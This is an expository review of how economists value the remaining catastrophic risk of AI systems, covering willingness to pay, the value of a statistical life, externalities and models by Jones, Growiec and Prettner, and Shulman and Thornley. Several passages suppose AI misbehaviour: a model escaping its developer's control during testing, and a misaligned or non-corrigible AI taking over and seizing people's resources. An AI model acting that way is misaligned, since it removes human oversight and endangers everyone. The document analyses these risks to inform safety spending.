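# How users and markets price the remaining catastrophic risk of deployed AI systems

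## What it means to put a price on a remaining catastrophic risk

The price of a risk is the amount people give up to avoid it, or the amount they demand for bearing it. Households pay such a price when they buy smoke detectors. Insurers charge it in their premiums, and lenders collect it as extra interest from borrowers who may default. General-purpose AI systems, meaning the chatbots and software agents now on sale, carry risks ranging from a wrong answer to, in some experts' view, the deaths of a large part of humanity. Developers add safeguards before release, but some danger remains, and people and firms still buy the systems. The economic question is whether buyers, insurers and investors pay or charge anything for the remaining danger.

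### Residual and catastrophic risk

Residual risk is the chance of harm that remains after a system's safeguards are in place. The EU's AI Act (*Article 9*, European Commission) requires the overall residual risk of a high-risk system to be "judged to be acceptable". Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff test a model, consider the scale and probability of the harm it could still do, and decide whether to accept the residual risk. If the risk is too large, the company does not deploy the model without further safeguards. This yes-or-no decision doesn't put a monetary value on the risk, so a price has to come from somewhere else.

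Paying for a risk is also different from reducing it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) counts as mitigation only measures that lower the likelihood or severity of harm, which excludes risk transfer. Insurance is a form of risk transfer. Unless the insurer also requires better safeguards, insurance changes which company pays for an accident but not how likely the accident is or how much harm it does.

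Catastrophic risk is a small chance of very large harm, but people disagree by several orders of magnitude about how large the harm must be. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains that for insurers a catastrophe starts at roughly hundreds of millions of dollars, and uses a separate term, "societal-scale risk", for losses above about $50 billion. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. AI researchers often mean mass death or human extinction. A software failure that costs businesses $300 million would therefore be a catastrophe to an insurer but far too small to count as one for many of the people who warn about AI.

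*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent attempt to estimate the probability of the remaining catastrophic risks, a survey of 272 experts run in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Even assuming that governments and companies adopt pragmatic mitigations, the experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 5% for all 24 kinds of risk, and above 10% for five of them.

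The researchers describe these numbers as averages of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. The 24 kinds of risk overlap, so their probabilities can't simply be added. The top five include inequality and environmental harm as well as weapons and dangerous capabilities. Financial damage or the collapse of democratic institutions could also meet the threshold without any deaths. For extinction alone, Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting tournament in which participants gave AI roughly a 3% chance of causing it this century.

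### Turning a probability into money

The simplest way to price a risk is by its expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million has an expected loss of $1,000. Few people would take on that gamble for exactly $1,000, and the extra they charge for bearing the uncertainty is the risk premium. An insurer of 100,000 houses can predict the year's fires fairly well, so it can keep the risk premium low. It can't do the same for correlated losses, where a shared cause hits many policyholders at once.

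Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person or firm would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a risk. For risks of death, economists usually report it as the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is WTP for a small cut in the risk of death divided by the size of the cut. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the standard example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to lower their own chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. One fewer of them would then be expected to die, and together they would have paid $10 million, which is the VSL. The VSL is not the amount anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

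Ten million dollars is a round figure for the value of a statistical life, which changes over time. The US Department of Transportation adjusts its estimate for prices and real incomes. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now lists $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

The EPA based its standing estimate on 26 studies. Twenty-one compared wages in more and less dangerous jobs, a revealed preference method, which infers a valuation from what people actually buy or do. The other five used stated preference, which takes a valuation from answers to survey questions. In the wage studies, a worker who gives up pay for a safer job gets all the added safety. People often value other people's safety too, and the EPA notes that they will often pay more for a measure that also protects others. Its Science Advisory Board accepted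 in principle that willingness to pay for such "public" risk reductions can differ from willingness to pay for "private" ones, but found the research too limited to adjust the official figures.

### Who would bear the loss

Five kinds of party make decisions in which an allowance for an AI catastrophe could appear. Each would bear a different piece of it.

| Party | Part of a catastrophe it would bear | Decision that would show it |
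|---|---|---|
| Individual users | Their own death, injury or lost income, at about the same odds as non-users | Whether to subscribe, switch, quit or pay extra for a safer system |
| Firms that deploy AI | Damage to their own operations, and claims from people they harm, up to what they own | What they deploy, how fast, and how much cover they buy |
| Insurers | Claims under policies that cover the event, up to the policy limits, possibly thousands at once | The premium, the limit, an exclusion or a refusal |
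| Bondholders | Default, inflation, or not being alive to spend the money | The yield they demand on long-dated bonds |
| Shareholders of AI companies | The value of their shares and, because of limited liability, normally no more | The price they pay for the shares |

The table leaves out most of humanity, even though people who neither use AI systems nor own any shares could die in a catastrophe that one causes. It also leaves out governments, although Trout and colleagues call them the de facto insurer of last resort, which makes taxpayers an unlisted party to all five rows. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the experts judged users and the general public, who have the least say over the safeguards, to be the most vulnerable to AI risks. They assigned most of the responsibility for reducing those risks to developers, governments and standards bodies.

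### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An AI system has 1 billion users. Each year it has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing an event that kills 1 in every 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people, including non-users. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million for everyone.

- The event would kill 8 million people. At a chance of 1 in 10,000, that is 800 expected deaths a year.
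- At $10 million each, those 800 deaths make a social cost of $8 billion a year, or $8 for each user.
- Any one person's chance of dying in the event is 1 in 10,000 times 1 in 1,000, which is 1 in 10 million a year. Multiplied by $10 million, it is worth $1.

Each of the 8 billion people on Earth should be willing to pay about $1 a year to eliminate the danger to themselves, for a total of about $8 billion a year.

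Suppose one user, who accounts for a billionth of all use, quits. If the risk is proportional to use, it falls by a billionth for everyone. Each person's own risk was valued at $1 a year, so quitting is worth a billionth of a dollar a year to the user and $8 a year to the world's 8 billion people combined.

Using the Transportation Department's value of a statistical life only raises the $8 to $11.36. Applying one American figure to everybody matters more. Willingness to pay depends on income, so a total based on what each person could actually pay would be lower. Using the same figure for everyone reflects a moral judgement that all lives count equally. A risk premium would raise the estimate. The $8 is only an expected loss, and doesn't account for 8 million people dying together, at a cost of $80 trillion on this valuation, possibly after thousands of years without a catastrophe.

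Proportionality is the most doubtful assumption. If the danger comes from a handful of malicious users, an ordinary subscriber contributes almost nothing to it, and a charge of $8 is too high for that person. If the danger comes from the model's existence (for example, because someone could steal it or because it escapes its developer's control during testing), quitting lowers the risk only if the lost revenue changes what the developer builds. In both cases, the ordinary user's private benefit from quitting is worth even less than a billionth of a dollar.

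### The externality

An externality is a cost that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. For any single subscription in the example, these people include the other 999,999,999 users and the 7 billion people who do not use the system. The buyer bears one part in 8 billion of the harm the subscription adds.

*Cognitive Debt* (2026) models societies that come to depend on AI. Each adopter treats the total systemic risk as given, and so ignores the expected loss that their own adoption adds. A planner choosing for everyone would count that loss, which is how much extra adoption adds to systemic risk, times how fast the probability of a loss rises with that risk, times the expected size of the loss if it occurs. The model also has an arms-race effect, in which everyone would prefer a world with less AI use but anyone who cuts back alone falls behind, so the private return to quitting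 is negative.

Sellers are in a similar position. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that firms capture the private gains from frontier development but don't factor the costs of catastrophic risk into their decisions about what to release and how far to scale it. Competition does little to correct this, since a user who switches to an equally risky system does not lower anyone's risk. On the more ordinary problem of false outputs, the paper argues that even perfect competition would not make firms account for the cost, because nearly all generative AI systems share the flaw.

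AI catastrophe may be an unusual externality, since the people who build the system would die with everyone else, but sharing the danger may do little to deter them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build AI with general human-level abilities. In the model, the harm falls on all the racing players alike, yet a higher risk of catastrophe still fails to stop them. The example suggests that one reason is that a developer's staff bear only a tiny share of the total risk. Suppose the developer has 10,000 employees (also an invented figure). If it withdrew its system altogether, the reduction in risk would be worth $8 billion a year, of which its own staff would account for $10,000.

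Altruism is the more serious objection. Suppose a user gives a stranger's safety 1% of the weight they give their own. Quitting is then worth about 8 cents a year to them, which is only a small sum but 80 million times what it would be worth if they counted only their own safety. A user who weighs everyone equally would count the full $8. Some people may therefore give up a product on principle. Their decision depends on both how much they care about strangers and how dangerous they think the system is, and an economist cannot separate the two from the cancelled subscription alone.

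In this example, the system is still worth keeping on the market if a typical user gets more than $8 a year of benefit beyond the subscription price. Ideally, users would also pay an $8 yearly charge for the risk. If the yearly chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, the charge would be $800 and many users would presumably leave.

### Belief, collective valuation and purchase

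A risk can therefore have a low market price and a high valuation. Suppose three groups of selfish users put the yearly chance of the event at zero, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Even to a member of the third group, quitting is worth only a ten-millionth of a dollar, so all three groups will buy the same subscriptions at the same prices. An analyst could not tell them apart from any amount of sales data.

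The same people would split if they voted on a levy of 50 cents a year on everybody to pay for a safeguard that removes the risk entirely. The first group would vote no. The other two would vote yes, because each voter would give up 50 cents and gain safety worth $1 or $100 to them. Voting separates the groups because the levy binds everybody, so each voter's 50 cents buys the whole reduction in risk.

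Three questions need separate evidence: what people believe about the risk, what they would pay collectively to reduce it, and what their own purchases reveal. Expert surveys provide evidence about belief. For collective willingness to pay, there are calculations. For example, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person. Subscription figures don't measure belief or collective willingness to pay.

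Insurers and investors avoid part of this problem. A bondholder cannot make a catastrophe less likely by selling a bond, but the bond's payoff depends on the whole risk, so a change in belief can change the price the bondholder will accept. However, insurers and investors each count only their own losses. Suppose a life insurer in the example fully accepts the 1-in-10,000 figure and has a million policies, each paying $100,000 on death. The event would lead to about 1,000 claims, or $100 million, in a single year. Multiplying that by the probability and dividing by the number of policies gives an expected cost of one cent per policy a year, for a risk that the policyholder values at a dollar.

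## What avoiding the risk would be worth on standard valuations of life

Economists can estimate what people would collectively pay for a safer world, without asking anyone about AI, by applying the value of a statistical life (VSL) to the reduction in everyone's chance of death. The estimate requires a probability of catastrophe and a reason to think that people value avoiding a chance of dying alongside everyone else as much as they value avoiding the same chance of dying in a car crash.

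The result measures only the benefit of avoiding the risk. To know how much to spend, an economist also has to know how much each dollar lowers the risk.

### From Covid to $100,000 a person

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares the risk from AI to the Covid-19 pandemic. Covid-19 had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Americans cut back their economic activity so much that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

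Jones puts little weight on the comparison with Covid, because the pandemic was short and he sees little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier paper, he and two colleagues calculated that society would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid Covid, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the New York Fed economist Danial Lashkari adds that Covid deaths and the cost of preventing them were well defined, while both are more speculative for AI. He suggests climate change as another comparison and puts US spending on it at 0.6% to 1.2%, presumably of GDP.

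Covid also differs in who gained from caution. People who stayed at home in 2020 lowered their own chance of infection, so much of the 4% was self-protection, whereas cancelling an AI subscription gives the subscriber almost no protection.

Jones then applies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 a person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000, but it protects 40 or more years of remaining life. If people spread the payment over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, which Jones rounds to 5% of GDP.

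### A model in which spending lowers the risk

The $100,000 would buy the complete removal of a 1% risk, but nobody offers that. Jones therefore builds a model in which one representative person divides income between consumption and safety. Extinction can happen once, at the end of a period of about ten years. Spending on safety lowers the risk, but each extra dollar lowers it less than the one before, and no amount removes it entirely. The person does best by spending until the last dollar reduces wellbeing today by as much as it adds in expected future life.

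Jones gives an approximate formula for the best share of GDP to spend. Without the time subscripts, it is:

s ≈ φ · δ₀ · β · V / (u′(y) · y) − 1 / (ξ · T · y)

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| s | Share of GDP spent on reducing the risk (spending per person, x, divided by y) | The unknown |
| y | Income per person | 1, by choice of units |
| δ₀ | Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% |
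| φ | Share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove | 0.5 |
| β | Weight given today to wellbeing one period later | 0.99 a year, or about 0.90 over ten years |
| V | Wellbeing over the rest of life, for someone who survives the period | See next row |
| u′(y) | Extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption; dividing V by it converts V into money | V/u′(y) is $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption |
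| ξ | Share of the removable risk that disappears if society spends its whole GDP on safety for one year | 0.5 |
| T | Years until the risk is realised | 10 |

The first term is willingness to pay to eliminate the removable part of the risk. The second is a deduction that grows as spending becomes less effective.

In an example on his slides, Jones applies the $10 million to a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live. Ten years later that person has 30 years left, worth $7.5 million. After discounting, this equals about 120 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. Avoiding a 1% risk of losing those years is therefore worth 1.2 years of consumption. Spending can remove only half the risk, so the first term is 0.6. The second term is 1 divided by (0.5 × 10 × 1), or 0.2. Subtracting gives 0.4, so in this example 40% of GDP should go to safety.

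The exact solution is 15.8%. The approximation assumes that a dollar is worth the same to people however much they have already given up. With the model's risk aversion, someone who has lost 40% of their consumption would value another dollar nearly three times as much as before. The approximation also understates how quickly the returns to spending diminish. Both errors shrink when the amounts are smaller. At a risk of 0.5%, the first term falls to 0.3 and the formula gives 10%, compared with an exact solution of 8.3%.

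Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP | Extinction risk left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
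| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| People also value one future generation, as large as the present one | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also runs 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values. The initial risk varies from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending can remove from 0% to 100%, and the VSL from $5 million to $15 million. On average, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% is best in 65.1% of the runs. Spending nothing is best in 33.1%, where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. When Jones lets the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7% of GDP, and spending nothing is best in 12.8% of the runs.

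### Counting every year of the cost

The 15.8% does not fit Jones's other baseline figures. Lashkari restates the spending rule in terms of the VSL. If a statistical life is worth $10 million, the last dollar spent per person must lower that person's risk of death by 1 in 10 million. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $85,000 a person, each dollar lowers the risk by an average of only about 0.3 in 10 million. Even the first dollar lowers it by only about 0.4 in 10 million, so the rule does not justify any spending.

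Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. It would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At a value of a statistical life of $10 million, that reduction is worth about $33,000, or about a quarter of the cost.

The mismatch appears to come from the units. Jones measures the value of remaining life in years of consumption, but his formula counts only one year's spending on a ten-year programme. Correcting this in the baseline has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The 8.3% he reports for a 0.5% risk becomes the answer for a 5% risk. His 1% baseline risk becomes equivalent to a 0.1% risk in the original formula, for which Jones says the best amount to spend is zero. The simulations use the same formula, so their averages are also too high for the risks they assume.

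Spending is therefore justified only if the risk is higher than 1% or safety measures work much better than the baseline ones, and neither is far-fetched. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

Jones's August 2025 slides end with the more modest claim that spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP or about $300 per American, is straightforward to justify. By Lashkari's rule, this is worth spending if it lowers each American's risk of death by about 3 in 100,000, for example from 1% to 0.997%.

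### Extinction weighed against rapid growth

In Jones's model, AI arrives whatever anyone decides. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask whether a benevolent planner would want it at all. They consider transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Their scenarios depend on four probabilities:

- p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives.
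- p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the main decisions, with no way for people to intervene.
- p₃ is the chance that an AI that takes over is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with human flourishing.
- p₄ is the chance that an AI with good goals at first is non-corrigible, meaning that it can't adjust those goals when they later turn out to be harmful.

The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is then p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. If each of the four probabilities is 50%, the first route contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. Growiec and Prettner know of no survey that asks experts for each of them separately, so they offer their own values only as illustrations.

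Without a takeover, consumption in their model grows by 1.75% a year. With a takeover by a well-aligned and corrigible AI, which they call cornucopia, it might grow by 30% a year. How large a chance of immediate extinction the planner should accept for that growth depends almost entirely on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing (logarithmic utility), the planner accepts a risk of up to 45% at a discount rate of 3% a year. With somewhat higher risk aversion, which they consider more realistic, wellbeing has an upper limit however rich people become, and the planner accepts a risk of no more than 0.28%.

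Jones found a similar gap in a 2024 paper. The acceptable risk fell from 33% with logarithmic utility to 2% or less with greater risk aversion. But if AI also halved mortality, even his risk-averse planner would accept a risk of about 25%, because dying of cancer is as bad for a person as being killed by AI.

Growiec and Prettner measure willingness to pay with the equivalent variation, which here is the fraction of consumption that people in the safe cornucopia could keep and still be as well off as in a world with the same growth and some risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility and a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the fraction is 0.125, so people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove the risk. Growiec and Prettner regard 87.5% as a lower bound because, with greater risk aversion, the planner would either refuse to build the AI or give up nearly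 everything.

However, people would give up 87.5% of an income that grows by 30% a year, and the remaining eighth would exceed today's consumption after about seven years. If growth were 5%, the WTP would fall to 71%. Much of the payment therefore comes out of income that the AI has yet to produce, so it can't be compared directly with Jones's share of present GDP. The calculation also assumes that the payment removes the whole risk. Growiec and Prettner call the present underinvestment in safety "colossal", but their result does not show how much risk an extra billion dollars would remove.

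### An ordinary cost-benefit test

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley evaluate a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, using the test that US agencies already use for safety regulations. They do not model the economy. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

The calculation begins with the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimates of the risk of catastrophe over the next hundred years: 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade. Since at least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, an American's risk of dying in one is about 1% over the decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

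They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

- A reduction of 0.1 points saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- At $7 million each, the lowest VSL in the Transportation Department's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, as if all the benefit came at the end, they are worth $646 billion.

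The package passes the test even without counting foreign lives or future generations. Under the assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable (a reduction of 0.5 points, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

Most of the money would go to biosecurity. AI safety and governance would receive at most $10 billion, so the result is little help in deciding whether society should spend several per cent of GDP on them. On the cautious assumptions, though, the first $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by only about 0.0015 percentage points.

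The externality gives individuals little private reason to buy this safety, and Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should pay for it.

### Stretching a small-risk valuation

The wage and car-price studies behind the value of a statistical life (VSL) concern small risks. Shulman and Thornley give 1 in 10,000 as a typical risk reduction, for which a person would pay $1,000 at a VSL of $10 million. Jones applies the same VSL to a 1% risk, which is 100 times as large. For the 10% risk that Growiec and Prettner consider, multiplying the risk by the VSL would give $1 million per person, or nearly twelve years of GDP per person. Few people could raise that much, so willingness to pay has to grow more slowly than the risk.

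Both models allow for this by making it more painful to give up consumption as less of it is left. That is partly why Jones's exact figure is so far below 40%, and why the figure in *The Economics of p(doom)* can't exceed 100%. But the rate at which the pain increases is an assumption, because nobody has observed ordinary workers trading pay against a 10% chance of death.

Income limits what people can pay to remove a risk but not what they could demand for accepting one. In Growiec and Prettner's calculation with the more realistic risk aversion, raising growth from 30% to 40% a year increases the acceptable risk of extinction only from 0.28% to 0.30%. Hardly any amount of extra wealth would compensate people for a 1% risk. Whether the standard VSL overstates or understates the value of avoiding a large risk therefore depends partly on whether people have to pay for their own safety or AI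 developers have to pay them for permission to impose the risk.

Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Growiec and Prettner think people may accept a risk to their own life more readily than an equal risk to humanity, since others would survive an individual's death and have children. They test a range of discount rates, reasoning that an extra aversion to extinction would work like a higher rate. When Jones includes future people in one variation, the best share almost doubles. Shulman and Thornley suggest using a higher VSL for deaths in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic, as the EPA and the UK Treasury have recommended for cancer deaths.

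According to the economist Joshua Gans, Judy Chevalier inferred a much lower value, about $750,000 a life, from what society spends on protection against asteroids. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $7,500 a person instead of $100,000, and even Jones's uncorrected formula gives zero as the best amount to spend in the baseline. But asteroid budgets reflect political attention and the cost of telescopes as well as the value of lives. A government that can find most of the dangerous asteroids cheaply has no reason to spend the full amount its citizens would be willing to pay.

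### What the money would buy

The estimate of how much spending reduces the risk is the weakest part of these calculations. Before solving his model, Jones offers a rough guess that spending 1% more would lower the probability of extinction by at least 0.01%. Lashkari puts a double question mark beside this step. If the guess is right, the best amount to spend is about $1,000 a person. Jones's full model gives almost $14,000 a year, partly because spending is many times more effective in the model than in his guess.

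Shulman and Thornley are more optimistic still about what spending can achieve. Their $400 billion is about 1.4% of one year's US GDP. In Jones's baseline, spending that much would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of the reduction they expect. They defend that estimate by imagining a huge number of worlds that all fit what we know about ours and asking whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They find this plausible and say that a full defence would take more space than they have. Jones accounts for the uncertainty by simulating nearly the whole possible range of effectiveness, but his assumption that every value in that range is equally likely is itself a guess.

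It is also unclear what the money would pay for. Gans argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow the technology's progress dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable economically. Lashkari makes the milder point that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. If so, much of the cost of safety would be lost economic growth, which Jones's separate budget for safety would leave out.

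Shulman and Thornley list measures that would not require a general slowdown, including research on aligning AI systems with human intentions and on understanding how neural networks work. Jones asks, without settling the question, whether to slow down and invest in safety research or to concentrate on narrow systems, such as those for medical research. Gans is right that a slowdown would be costly, but it could still be worth the cost. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner with realistic risk aversion gives up even 30% annual growth when the risk of extinction is above 0.28%.

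### Disputed probabilities

Lashkari's other main criticism is of the survey that Jones uses for his expert estimates. The 2,778 researchers who answered may have been overconfident or influenced by the wording, and people tend to overestimate very small probabilities. Lashkari also quotes the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who objects that people already worried about existential risk funded, worded and analysed the survey, and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who says that many of the questions take the perspective of people who expect disaster.

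Shulman and Thornley concede part of this, noting that answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording. They reply that the estimates don't have to be accurate as long as the risk exceeds some low value. That reply is a good defence of their $10 billion for AI, but it is a poor defence of spending 8% of GDP, since halving the risk in Jones's model can cut the best amount to spend to zero. Jones himself allows for moderate exaggeration by using 1% instead of the survey's 5% or 10%. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates from almost zero to almost 100% and, without choosing among them, calculate what a planner would do at each level of risk.

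Gans argues that if people find a superintelligent AI valuable, they won't threaten to switch it off, so it will have no need to kill them in self-defence. His argument does not cover an AI that harms people when it isn't under threat, for example by taking the energy and materials they need to live. Growiec and Prettner describe this as the most obvious way for a takeover to go wrong.

Lashkari suggests that a planner who dislikes not knowing the odds could consider every plausible probability, instead of a single one, and choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Disagreement among experts would then usually be a reason to spend more, because the planner would act on the highest estimate considered plausible. Someone would still have to decide which estimates are plausible, and if those near 100% were included, the most pessimistic experts would in effect determine how much to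 spend.

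## Asking people what they would pay for a safer system

Jones values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 a person. He applied a value of life from other settings to AI, without asking Americans whether they would pay that amount. Economists could instead ask people directly what they would pay for a safer AI system. The answers could reflect things that wage data miss, such as how people feel about strangers dying along with them. But respondents don't have to pay the amount they state, so a researcher has to design the question to resemble a real decision about money.

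### A yes or no to a stated price

In contingent valuation, a researcher describes something that people can't yet buy and asks whether they would pay a stated price for it. This question is easier to answer than "How much would you pay?", and it is more like the choice a shopper faces. Someone who accepts $5 might also have accepted $50, so the researcher varies the price at random across respondents and measures how the share who say yes falls as the price rises.

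Suppose a researcher offers 1,000 people a safer version of a chatbot, with 200 people at each of five prices. The numbers are invented.

| Extra price a month | $1 | $3 | $5 | $10 | $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 80% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 10% |

The median WTP is $5, because half the respondents would pay at least that much. The mean is at least $5.50. This lower bound assumes that 10% of people would pay exactly $20, the next 20% exactly $10, and so on down the table. The mean could be much higher, since nobody saw a price above $20. If the 10% willing to pay the most would pay $100 each, it rises to $13.50. The median is roughly the highest charge that could win a majority vote, while a cost-benefit test uses the mean because it adds up everyone's WTP.

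The researcher also has to tell respondents how they would pay. As in the worked example at the start, a selfish respondent would see no point in being the only one to pay extra for a safer subscription, but might vote for a levy on everybody. A researcher asking about catastrophic risk should therefore describe a rule that raises everyone's bill, and state how much safer it would make everyone.

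### Choosing between systems

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between products that differ in several features, and the researcher works out from their choices how much each feature matters, so people never state a value for safety directly. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) describes the steps. The researcher picks the features, called attributes, and a few possible levels for each. For a chatbot, the attributes might be its accuracy, its monthly price and whether outside auditors have confirmed that it meets a safety standard. Showing every combination would take too long, so software selects a set in which the attributes vary almost independently. If the safer systems always cost more, the researcher couldn't separate the effect of safety on people's choices from the effect of price.

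The analysis relies on random utility theory, which *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) also uses in an experiment on how people weigh ethical principles for AI systems. The theory assumes that each option has a value to a person that the researcher can't observe, and that the person picks the option with the highest value. A statistical model then finds the coefficients that best account for the choices.

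Suppose the coefficient on meeting the safety standard is 0.30 and the coefficient on price is −0.06 per dollar a month. *Destination Drone* (2026), a study of drone deliveries in Japan, gives the usual formula, in which WTP is the coefficient on the feature divided by minus the coefficient on price:

WTP = 0.30 / 0.06 = $5 a month

The standard adds 0.30 to the value of a system and each extra dollar in price subtracts 0.06, so a $5 higher price cancels the gain. If two systems are otherwise identical, including in price, a standard logit model predicts that 57% of people will choose the safer one. If the safer system costs $5 more, the model predicts an even split, and if it costs $10 more, the predicted share falls to 43%.

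The $5 is what the average respondent would pay to move from the base level of the attribute to the better one. A researcher can calculate it only if price is one of the attributes, as *Efficient and Accessible Discrete Choice Experiments* (2025) points out. Otherwise the experiment shows which features people care about more, but not how much they would pay for any of them.

Brauner warns that some respondents look at one or two attributes and ignore the rest. If so many ignore the price that its coefficient shrinks to −0.03, the estimated willingness to pay doubles to $10, even though nobody cares more about safety. If respondents instead ignore the safety attribute because a 1 in 10,000 chance means nothing to them, the estimate falls towards zero.

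### A bid against a random price

Researchers can have people bid real money using an incentive-compatible procedure, in which people do best by telling the truth. The usual one is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. A person states the most they would pay, and a random draw then sets the price. If the price is no higher than the bid, the person buys at that price; otherwise, there is no sale.

The table gives the outcomes for someone to whom the product is worth $6.

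| Price drawn | Bid of $4 | Bid of $6 | Bid of $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | Buys, gains $3 | Buys, gains $3 | Buys, gains $3 |
| $5 | No sale | Buys, gains $1 | Buys, gains $1 |
| $7 | No sale | No sale | Buys, loses $1 |
| $9 | No sale | No sale | No sale |

Bidding $8 instead of the truthful $6 changes the outcome only if the price falls between the two, in which case the buyer pays more than the product is worth. A buyer who bids $4 misses a bargain if the price falls between $4 and $6, and otherwise does as well as with the truthful bid. If every price from $0 to $10 is equally likely, the buyer gains $1.80 on average by bidding truthfully and $1.60 with either of the other bids. Being wrong by $2 therefore costs only 20 cents on average, so people have little reason to think hard about their bid.

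The method also works only for goods that the researcher can deliver, such as a guarantee against a data leak, so researchers can't use it to measure what people would pay for a lower chance of human extinction.

### Bids for protection from a data leak

Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, ran an experiment of this kind with 610 people from an online research panel. Participants shopped in a simulated store, where a standard basket earned 20 coins (50 coins were worth $1) and a basket personalised by AI earned 35. To get the personalised basket, they had to hand over personal data, which might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm and raise a later price by 30 coins. In the control groups, a lottery imposed the same surcharge without any leak. Some participants knew that the chance of the surcharge was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and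 50%.

Among people who knew the chance, about half used the AI, whether they faced a possible leak or a lottery. Among those who knew only a range for the chance, 56% used it when they faced a lottery, 42% when data on their preferences might leak, and 34% when their age, gender and income range might leak. The surcharge was the same throughout, so the combination of a privacy threat and vague odds put people off.

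Participants then bid between 0 and 30 coins for a label that guaranteed there would be no leak in a second round. In the control groups, the label guaranteed protection from the lottery instead. Nobody should have bid more than 15 coins, because the personalised basket was worth only 15 more than the standard one, which carried no risk. Erlei and colleagues expected people who had avoided the AI to bid 15 and people who had used it to bid less. Instead, users bid 17.7 coins on average (about 35 cents) and non-users bid 13.6.

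Erlei and colleagues conclude that people will pay for transparency about privacy, and even overpay for certainty, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. The average bid was close to the optimum of 15, but 15 is also the midpoint of the permitted range, so people bidding at random would have averaged about the same. Bids were about as high in the control groups, where no data could leak, which suggests people were paying mainly to avoid the surcharge.

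Overbidding also cost users very little. Users who knew the odds bid 17.3 coins on average for the label, which was worth 9 coins to any of them who cared only about the expected loss. If every price was equally likely, bidding 17.3 instead of 9 cost such a user just over 2 cents on average.

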